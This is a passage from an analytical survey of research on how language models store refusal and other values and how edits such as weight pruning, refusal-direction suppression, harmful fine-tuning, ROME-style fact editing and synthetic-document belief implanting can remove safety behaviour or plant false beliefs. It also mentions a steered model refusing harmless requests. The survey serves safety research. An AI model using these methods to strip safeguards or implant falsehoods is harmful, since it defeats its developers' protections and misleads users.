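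Non-linearity might also help a defender. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent functions that stay constant around each training example. A linear model cannot do this if it gives different outputs for different examples. Ordinary training does not aim for this constancy, and it favours units that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues suspect that this is why small matched changes work so well. A developer could try to train a model whose values stay constant when its weights change, or one whose gradient poorly predicts the effect of all but very small steps. How far that can succeed depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change.

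## Where models store refusal and other values

How cleanly someone can edit a real model's values depends on how the model stores them, and studies of this seem to conflict. Some trace refusal to about 3 per cent of a model's weights, or to a single activation direction. Others find that refusal overlaps with everything else the model has learned and has no separate location.

Distinguishing three properties resolves most of the conflict. A value is concentrated if a small share of the weights carries it. It has low-dimensional control if changing activity along a few directions is enough to strengthen or weaken it. It is separable if someone can change it without much harm to the model's general ability.

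A value can have one of these properties and lack the others. In the four-weight memory, the edit −2*k*₁ changed every weight, so the item was not concentrated, yet the edit followed a single direction and did not change the output for *k*₂. A house's main switch, by contrast, controls all the lights from one place but also turns off the fridge. The protection claim depends on separability. Concentration and low-dimensional control affect how easily an attacker can find a change and how compactly the change can be described, but don't determine what else it damages.

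### Deleting weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusal and for little else. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat, a family of open-weight chat models that Meta released in 2023. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would affect the model's refusals and its answers to ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions.

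Deleting less than 3 per cent of the weights, chosen in this way, raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from zero to over 90 per cent. When the requests also used known tricks for weakening refusals, deleting less than 1 per cent was enough. Low-rank changes gave a similar result. The matrices in the smaller model are sums of up to 4,096 rank-one pieces, and changing fewer than 100 of them, or about 2.5 per cent, removed most refusals.

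The deletions moderately reduced the model's general ability. Its average score on six tests was 58 per cent before the deletions and stayed above 50 afterwards. Three of the tests offer two options per question and three mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5 per cent. The deletions therefore removed at most about two-fifths of the model's lead over guessing. Low-rank changes could do less damage to general ability. After one of them, the model failed to refuse 71 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use, but its average test score was still 58 per cent.

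Random deletion did much more harm relative to its effect on refusal. Removing 10 per cent of the weights at random pushed the average below 50 but only weakened the refusals. The arithmetic of matched changes predicts this difference between accidental and directed damage.

Wei and colleagues counted a reply as a failure to refuse if it lacked the usual phrases of refusal. Garbled replies would count too, and some of the deletions may have produced them. The accuracy scores make it unlikely that garbling explains the whole result, but they don't measure how well the altered models carried out harmful requests.

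Wei and colleagues tested whether a defender could protect refusal by freezing the weights most important for it. They fine-tuned the smaller model on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals by accident. After training on 10 examples, the model failed to refuse 53 per cent of harmful requests when all its weights could change and 23 per cent when two-thirds were frozen. After 100 examples, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Their deletions identify weights that refusal depends on in the finished model, but changes to other weights can also defeat refusal.

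### Copying weights

Deleting weights shows which ones a behaviour needs, but not which ones are enough to produce it. To find those, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied groups of weights from an aligned model into an unaligned model of the same design and counted how often the unaligned model refused afterwards. They used a pair of Qwen-design models and a pair of Llama-design models, each model with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each of their three tests had 30 harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered.

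They compared feed-forward weights with attention weights, which move information between positions in the text. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on each test.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All feed-forward weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| Feed-forward weights of layers 8–11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

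Copying feed-forward weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights in both pairs. In a further check on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful requests, copying feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals and copying attention weights produced 8. But feed-forward weights outnumber attention weights by about four to one in the Llama design and seven to one in the Qwen design. Copying them replaces most of the network, so the experiment doesn't show that they carry more of the refusal behaviour per weight.

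Other methods point to other parts of the model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews one method that traces harmful output to particular attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, and another that copies whole layers from a safer model. Wei and colleagues found that in Llama-2-chat's feed-forward layers, the weights important for refusal overlapped less with those important for general ability than they did in the attention layers.

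To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the unaligned model, they added one block at a time, always choosing the one that restored the most refusals. They ran this search for each pair on each test, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six.

That regularity is striking, but two of the six choices depended on a tie-break. In one search on the Qwen pair, five of the seven blocks restored three refusals each, and in one on the Llama pair, no block restored any. The search broke these ties by choosing the block that produced the most harmless answers other than refusals. Layers 8 to 11 also had only a small lead in the larger check, with 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for the next-best block. These layers may well be the best single place to start, but most of the refusal behaviour needed other blocks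 too.

### Parts that work only together

In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored 3 refusals in total on one test and 1 on another, while copying them together restored 21 and 17. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found the same pattern in a larger model, with 320 billion weights. Changing any one group of weights removed little refusal, while changing all the groups together removed most of it.

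A researcher who tests one part at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that no part matters. Someone defending a model could likewise mistake the failure of each separate change for evidence of tamper resistance. When a value is spread out in this way, an attacker has to change more of the network, but the spread doesn't prevent the change or make it more damaging.

Adding aligned blocks sometimes lowered the number of refusals. In one search on the Qwen pair, refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches included at least one such fall. Some of these falls may be due to chance, because the models' answers were partly random and the search kept whichever block did best at each step, which favours lucky results. In the check with 100 requests, the final fall was only from 64 to 61. But refusals fell from 8 to 4 in one of the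 Llama searches, which suggests that aligned blocks can interfere with one another when the rest of the network comes from a different model.

Even with larger samples, copying would show only which weights are enough to produce refusals in the unaligned model. The aligned model may not depend on those weights to the same degree. In the Llama pair, the aligned model was also derived from a version trained to follow instructions, so the copied weights may carry some of that training. Locating a behaviour also doesn't establish where an edit to it would work best. Experiments on single facts have examined that question directly.

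### One direction or several

The evidence for the refusal direction comes from models' activations instead of their weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing activity along this direction prevented the models from refusing most harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

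This is strong evidence of low-dimensional control, because one direction out of several thousand accounted for most of the effect. Weights throughout the network contribute to the activity along that direction, so the result doesn't show that the behavior is concentrated in a few weights.

Arditi and colleagues caution that it is unclear what the direction represents. It might be harm, danger, or something that has no simple name. The direction also doesn't account for all refusal. After the change, the largest Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of requests in one test, but only 4 per cent when given its standard safety instructions. The altered model could therefore still refuse, although these instructions offer little protection against an attacker who runs the model.

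Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions and found a richer structure. They describe it as a cone, made up of all the combinations

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The *b*s are directions at right angles to one another, and every direction in the cone should affect refusal. The λs can't be negative because a negative value would reverse the effect of that component. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, but this happened more slowly in larger models.

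Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one refusal direction and found that activity along another, at right angles to it, also fell in later layers. The non-linear steps between layers had linked the two. In the linear memory, by contrast, a change at right angles to a key can't affect that key's output.

A stricter test then required that suppressing either direction leave the other's expression unchanged in every layer. The search still found several directions that affected refusal and came close to meeting this condition. In one small model, suppressing four of them together had more effect than suppressing the original direction, while suppressing fewer had less.

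These results suggest that refusal has some redundancy, so an attacker who suppresses one mechanism may leave others working. The redundancy seems limited, because five dimensions are very few in a space of 1,536 dimensions in the smallest of the Qwen models and 5,120 in the largest. But there may be more mechanisms, because every search aimed at the same kinds of answer, and Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out other regions that affect refusal.

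### Why one direction can do so much

A model may refuse a request that appears harmful, is beyond its abilities or leaves out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, one of the three models, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

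But strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful requests and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones. The style of refusal differed. One direction produced brief expressions of confusion, and another produced reminders that the model was not human.

Suppressing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, suppressing a direction computed from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals across all kinds, while suppressing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81 per cent. Arditi and colleagues also averaged over varied harmful requests, which may be why a single direction was so effective in their study.

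Joad and colleagues looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and many others specific to particular topics or styles. The 11 directions are largely different mixtures of these features. This fits both accounts of refusal, because refusal has several parts, but most of them share a core that one well-chosen direction can control.

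### Overlap with general ability

Wei and colleagues found some of the best evidence for entanglement. When they deleted the weights that ranked highest for refusal, without first excluding those that also served general ability, the model's average score fell from 58 to about 35 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. Removing only the most important of the 4,096 rank-one pieces lowered it to 38 per cent. Refusal depends on these parts of the network, but so does nearly everything else the model does.

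An attacker who knew only which weights mattered most for refusal would have badly damaged the model, as the protection claim predicts, but one who also measured which weights mattered for general ability could avoid most of that damage. Both results come from the same model, so heavy overlap between refusal and ability does not rule out changing refusal with fairly little damage to ability.

The changes that Arditi and colleagues studied had even smaller side effects. In the largest Llama-3 model, suppressing the refusal direction lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent, and the score on school-level mathematics from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent. In the other models too, scores on these two tests and a third, on science questions, mostly stayed within the range expected from chance. But scores on a test of truthfulness fell in every model, including a drop from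 61.8 to 59.5 per cent in the largest Llama-3 model.

This could be a sign that truthfulness and refusal depend on some of the same mechanisms. However, the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. Part of the loss was also avoidable, like the disturbance to *k*₃ in the four-weight memory, because it came from an imprecise choice of direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that would leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, the loss of truthfulness fell by about 40 per cent on average.

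### No subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, comparing each model's weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which that training had changed them most. All the combinations of these directions form a subspace.

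They then trained the aligned models further, on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in this subspace. This strengthened the effects of both kinds of training, compared with using random subspaces of the same size, whereas a subspace specific to safety should matter much more for harmful training than for mathematics. In the smallest Llama model, keeping half the directions gave 25 per cent accuracy in mathematics, compared with 22 to 23 per cent for random directions. The harm score, which another language model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.51, compared with 3.34 to 3.37 for random directions.

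The directions amplified useful and harmful behaviour only approximately equally, although Ponkshe and colleagues describe the effect as equal. In the Llama-2 model, half the directions preserved about 52 per cent of the rise in the harm score, compared with 21 to 25 per cent for random directions. They preserved 60 per cent of the rise in the mathematics score, compared with 50 per cent for random directions. That model could therefore have a subspace that is partly specific to safety.

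A second comparison is harder to reconcile with a separate safety subspace. If one existed, alignment training and harmful training should change the weights in similar places, because they push safety in opposite directions. But the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. The models' activations showed no clearer separation, as two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics problems.

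This is compatible with a single refusal direction, because the overlap measure compares the subspaces that activity occupies, not where the activity lies within them. Suppose that harmful prompts produce activity at the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), and harmless prompts at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pair of points spans the whole plane, so the overlap is complete. But the first coordinate perfectly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and reversing its sign would turn one kind of activity into the other. Ponkshe and colleagues make the related point that a direction can control refusal in one fixed model without belonging to a subspace that is unique to safety and remains stable as training continues.

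Entanglement did not protect these models. Harmful training raised the smallest Llama model's score from 2.80 to 4.07, nearly the 4.13 it had before alignment. The Llama-2 model's score rose from 1.74 to 3.41, and the largest Qwen model's from 1.30 to 2.12. The attack succeeded without a safety subspace to target, because ordinary training computes the necessary change from the examples.

The models could also lose safety without losing ability. When the smallest Llama model was trained on mathematics problems with some harmful examples mixed in, its harm score rose to 3.60 while its accuracy in mathematics rose from 13 to 37 per cent. Mathematics is a narrow measure of ability, but two Qwen models' scores on a general knowledge test also stayed almost constant under similar training. The overlap between harmful and useful weight changes mainly hindered defence, because filtering out the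 harmful part also removed much of the progress in mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so they can't rule out a more complicated boundary between safety and ability. Their models were also small. Overlap between safety and ability could still protect a model's values if training couldn't work around it, but training could work around the overlap they measured.

### Refusing and recognising harm

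These experiments measure whether a model refuses, which may be only the last step of a longer process. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and others found in 2025 that recognising harm and refusing are separable, with different directions that appear at different points in the text. A model can still represent a request as harmful after its refusal has been suppressed. If so, tampering with refusal may leave much of what the model learned about harm intact, which might make refusal easier for a defender to restore.

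Zong and colleagues also measured mistaken refusals by adding 100 harmless requests, selected for that purpose, to the larger check on the Qwen pair. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 33 refusals of these requests, along with the 61 refusals of harmful ones. Copying only layers 8 to 11 produced 1 refusal of a harmless request and 13 of harmful ones. Copying therefore transferred both correct and mistaken refusals, though not in fixed proportion.

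None of these studies locates honesty, fairness or any other broad value in a model's weights. Researchers have found activation directions for some other traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user, but this is evidence only that those traits can be controlled through a few directions.

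## Experiments that edit single facts

Researchers have edited facts in language models far more often than values, because a factual question has a definite answer that is easy to check. Experiments that edit facts bear on two parts of the protection claim: whether an attacker must find where a model stores something before changing it, and how much else the change disturbs.

### How an editing experiment runs

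Meng and colleagues named their editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after the rank-one formula it uses. In one of their examples, the fact to be edited has a subject (Pierre Curie), a relation (his area of work) and an object (physics). The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces physics with medicine.

The experimenter first chooses which weights to change. Meng and colleagues did this with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise obscures the subject's name, which tends to make the right answer less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores the activity from the first run at one position in one layer. If the right answer becomes likely again, that activity carries information about the fact.

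"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports tracing 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so ROME, the paper's editing method, changes a feed-forward matrix in the middle layers.

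After changing the weights, the experimenter tests the model. Meng and colleagues built a dataset for this called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements that a model would normally consider unlikely. For each edit, it supports four kinds of test:

- The fact itself: does the model now give "medicine" a higher probability than "physics"?
- Paraphrases: does the new answer also win when the question has different wording?
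- Neighbouring facts: does the model still give the old answer for similar subjects, such as other physicists?
- Free text: does the model write fluently about Curie, and does it describe him as a medical man?

In GPT-2 XL, ROME, which computes its edit directly, succeeded on 100 per cent of the edited facts and 96.4 per cent of the paraphrases. The score for neighbouring facts fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same facts also reached 100 per cent, but it did much more collateral damage, lowering the neighbouring score to 40.4 per cent.

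These scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Its probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited sentence, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers also judged ROME's text slightly less fluent than text from a restricted kind of fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency measure.

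CounterFact barely tests whether a model also updates the implications of an edited fact. For example, if Curie had worked in medicine, different colleagues would have reviewed his papers and a different faculty would have employed him. Later experiments tested such consequences, and editing did much worse on them.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which computes a change for many facts together and spreads it over several layers. They used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model's top answer was correct for 96.7 per cent of these facts and 89.7 per cent of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. Applying ROME to the same 10,000 facts one after another left the model with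 21 per cent accuracy on the edited facts and less than 1 per cent on unrelated ones.

Adding facts in sequence is harder than adding them all at once, because each change disturbs the earlier ones. *AlphaEdit*, a later method designed for sequential edits, restricts each edit to the null space of a sample of protected keys. The table gives its results, in percentages, after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100, to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

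| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score 50 in every column, so ROME and MEMIT did only a little better than chance on the edited facts. MEMIT did much better on GPT-J, where it succeeded on 98.6 per cent of the edited facts. AlphaEdit worked far better on Llama 3, but the score on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points. Those neighbouring facts may well lie outside the sample of protected keys.

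In 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* obtained nearly the same scores on the original models and then tested the method on newer ones. The method succeeded on 99.8 per cent of edited facts on a small Qwen2.5 model, but only 45 per cent on Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block, and the editing formula doesn't account for this step. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that model had preferred the false answer 46 per cent of the time before any editing, so the test could hardly have detected a success. An unusual design can evidently defeat a particular editing formula, but it would be much weaker protection against ordinary training, which computes gradients through the rescaling step.

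### Editing away from the place of storage

ROME worked best, on average, in the layers where causal tracing had located the facts, which seemed to confirm both the method and the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this connection one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine layers. If where a fact is stored matters for editing, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact has the strongest trace.

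Stronger traces at a layer did not predict more successful edits there. The study measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99 per cent at its usual layer, the sixth, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Many facts had their strongest traces far from the layers that editing methods normally change, but edits to those layers still worked on these facts. At the sixth layer, stronger traces went with slightly less success (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

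Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8. They repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Where a fact appeared to be stored explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

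That figure is partly due to how well the edits worked, because nearly all of them succeeded and left little variation to explain. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the variation that the choice of layer explained. For a tamperer, though, the near-universal success matters more than that figure. The conclusion also held for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and in GPT-2 XL.

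The design of transformers may explain why this happens. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit to one layer can add enough to this total to override what five or ten other layers contribute, even if the old fact is still stored where it was. But they note that changing the order of a model's layers badly damages the model, so the point at which information enters the stream should matter.

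Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, treating a successful edit as evidence of where information is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference with truthfulness, which is closer to a value than a single fact is. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, and earlier researchers had picked out the 16 whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Pushing the activity of those heads in a suitable direction made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads had little effect.

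That result is weaker evidence than it looks that the 16 heads store truthfulness, because the direction of each push came from the same activity measurements that had selected the heads. This gave the selected heads an advantage. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head in the model.

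They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each produced the full effect on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original measurements. If the same share holds across the model, roughly 200 heads could each control how truthful its answers are. The score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so the model couldn't do well by declining to answer, but the score didn't cover other abilities such as mathematics.

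An attacker therefore only needs to find a place in the model with enough influence over the output, even if the targeted fact or value is stored elsewhere. There seem to be many such places, so hiding where a value is stored, or spreading the value over more layers, is weak protection.

### Rewordings and accumulated damage

The argument that distributed representations protect a model rests on what these edits fail to change and what they damage. Some edits fail when the wording changes. Yan and colleagues found that ROME made the new answer the most likely one for every edited fact in a Llama-2 model. When they referred to the subject by a different form of its name, ROME's success rate fell to 61 per cent, and MEMIT's was 73 per cent.

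Part of this weakness comes from the editing method rather than from how the model stores facts. Yan and colleagues trained a small added module to make the keys for different forms of a name more alike. This raised ROME's success on rephrasings outside the module's training data from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent, while the share of related facts left intact fell by only 1.5 points.

Damage from repeated edits is harder to avoid. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited a model one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the score for neighbouring facts declined continuously and the model began to forget earlier edits, though it forgot almost three times fewer with MEMIT. With ROME, each new edit succeeded until the model abruptly collapsed, so the success of the latest edit did not show how much damage had built up.

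AlphaEdit delays this damage but doesn't prevent it. The reproduction study continued to 10,000 edits, far beyond the original tests. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, scores fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a broad knowledge test and from more than 0.8 to less than 0.1 on reading comprehension.

The edits also impaired the model's refusals, as measured by a test of whether it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones that merely sound harmful. Llama 3's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. This is evidence of entanglement, because none of the edits involved refusal. But the model also lost much of its general ability, so the result shows only that crude, large-scale editing can badly damage a value along with everything else, not that an attack aimed at the value must do the same.

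Other figures from the study are less reliable. After 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48 or 49 per cent in all four models tested, but after 10,000 it was back at 97.8 per cent in GPT-J. Further edits would not normally undo accumulated damage, so the test at 5,000 edits may have been faulty, but the study did not establish whether the recovery was real. Edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when their success rates were still excellent, and the study did not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

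### Representation shattering

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such damage in a model small enough to inspect. They invented a world of 2,048 numbered entities and arranged them in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Eight relations per ring give an entity's neighbours one to four steps away in either direction, for a total of 24. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on random walks through this world.

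The model learned more than a list of facts. It recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had seen, depending on the ring, and was almost as accurate on relations it could only infer, such as *A* coming before *B* when it had seen that *B* comes after *A*. On questions that combined two relations in a way it had not seen, it was 79 to 94 per cent accurate. Its internal activity also arranged the entities in rings.

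Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace a correct answer with an entity one to four steps further along the ring. This contradicts the other relations, because moving an entity's neighbour also changes what should lie two, three and four steps away. To measure the distortion, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities in the model's internal activity, as a table *D* before the edit and *D*′ after it, and calculated

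*R* = ‖*D*′ − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖

where ‖*D*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If no distance changes, *R* is zero. The table below shows the effect on facts about a different ring, which the editor was trying to preserve.

| Steps between old and new answer | Change in recall (points) | Change on combined relations (points) | Distortion *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −5.3 | 1.8 |
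| 2 | −66.7 | −71.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | −78.7 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | −78.9 | 27.3 |

An edit of two or more steps broke up the rings and destroyed most of what the model knew. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Even correcting a fact the model had got wrong lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, the distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy (*r*² = 0.905). Larger false edits also caused more distortion with other editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

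This is some of the best evidence for the protection claim. A precise edit to one fact did enormous damage because the fact belonged to a structure that the model used for everything else. Nishi and colleagues attribute this fragility to entangled, compressed storage. But their model had only two layers and stored only the three rings, while a full language model has far more capacity. In GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit typically lowered scores on neighbouring facts by less than 3 points.

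They also edited a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, whose internal activity arranges the months of the year in a ring. They made 36 edits that moved the answers to questions about months by one, two or three places. As the moves grew, the ring became more distorted and accuracy on a reasoning test declined gradually, without the sudden collapse seen in the small model.

The damage depended heavily on how far the new answer was from the old one, and moving the answer by a single step did very little damage. ROME also changes one answer without adjusting the related answers to agree with it. Training a model on a consistent set of new facts would push it to reorganise the structure rather than contradict it.

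### How deeply a model adopts a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared direct edits with training of that kind. They wanted to know whether a model merely repeats an implanted fact or treats it like one it learned normally, a property they call depth of belief. The term describes measurable behaviour and internal activity, and doesn't require the model to have beliefs in the human sense.

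One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They measured depth in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. For example, it might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives pressure. The model receives a warning that its training included something false, has to find the error in a text that states the fact, or argues over four turns with a second model that attacks it.
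- Internal representation is whether the model's activity for the false statement resembles its activity for true ones. Simple classifiers called probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones, provide the measurement.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, usually one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Each came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The researchers compared three methods: instructions in the prompt, AlphaEdit, and further training on synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks written by another model as if the fact were true. The main runs used 40,000 documents per fact, which cost about $80 to generate.

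Prompting led the model to apply the false fact in related tasks, but the model often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every measure. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of answers.

Training on documents implanted the false facts much more deeply. The model used most of them in its work and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. In a second model, designed for reasoning, longer reasoning made almost no difference, even when it was told to look for contradictions. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true, though they did the same for false facts supplied in a prompt. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of the falsehoods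 but missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of five false events from before then.

Surrounding knowledge offered some resistance. The least plausible facts were the hardest to implant and the easiest to dislodge. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well the training worked, with *r*² close to 0.6. A belief that conflicts with much of what a model knows is therefore harder to implant thoroughly, as the protection claim predicts, though training could still change much of the model's behaviour.

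### Small changes can go deep

These results could suggest that surgical edits have only shallow effects and that deeper changes require broad training. If so, a tamperer would have to choose between a precise change with little effect and a thorough one with more side effects. An edit can be called "surgical" because it changes the weights in a simple way or because it targets one narrow response, and the experiments separate the two.

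Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with rank-one updates instead of their usual rank-64 updates. The rank-one updates worked much worse after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes they also implanted the facts strongly. An update this compact can therefore make a deep change, but finding it takes more training.

The variety of the training material mattered more. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same background text. Greater variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much better at applying the fact to indirect consequences. Varied examples seem to force a change that works in many contexts, whereas a method that edits the model to produce one sentence can succeed without such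 a change.

Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. However, the comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it links a short subject to a short answer and the background stories didn't divide neatly into such pairs. With too little context, the separate edits did not connect into one story, and with too much, the keys became noisy. AlphaEdit's failure is therefore good evidence about present editors, but only weak evidence that no directly computed edit could make a deep change.

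The document training also had side effects. The model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to loosely related questions, though mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced this. The trade-off between precision and depth is therefore weaker, because a tamperer can use broad training to find a small change and add other material to limit the side effects.

### From a fact to a value

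Experiments on facts are an imperfect guide to editing values. Editors such as ROME make the new answer appear when a prompt names the fact's subject, but honesty has no such subject and no single correct answer. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a conceptual essay without experiments published in ICLR Blogposts, similarly distinguishes local rewrites of facts from changes to a model's persona or core tendencies, which it associates with broader training.

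This difference could protect values from fact editing. Someone who tried to remove honesty one answer at a time might need thousands of edits, and the damage would build up. But it doesn't protect them from other methods. Gröger and colleagues studied constant shifts that affected every input at once, and in Wang and Veitch's experiment, editing one attention head changed how truthfully a model answered a wide range of questions.

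Values may also lack the support that plausible facts get from related knowledge. The false law of gravity conflicts with a great deal of physics, but a model could know everything people have written about the importance of honesty and still give deceptive answers without contradicting any fact it has learned. However, a value's connections to other values may make it equally hard to change. Slocum and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest normative beliefs and larger systems of connected beliefs as topics for future work.

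It is also harder to check whether an edit has removed a value than whether it has changed a fact. An experimenter can list most of the ways to ask about Pierre Curie's profession, but nobody can list all the situations in which honesty should make a difference. A value could therefore seem to be gone in testing but still shape the model's behaviour in situations that weren't tested.

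## Experiments that edit moral behaviour directly

The methods that change facts in a model can also change its moral answers. An edit might change the answer to one moral question or a general tendency across many situations. An edit is evidence against the claim that distributed representations protect values from targeted tampering only if it changes a general tendency and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

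### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Some early evidence came from a network that handles no language. In 2023, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examined a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the reward, a piece of cheese, was in the top-right region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 69 per cent of the time.

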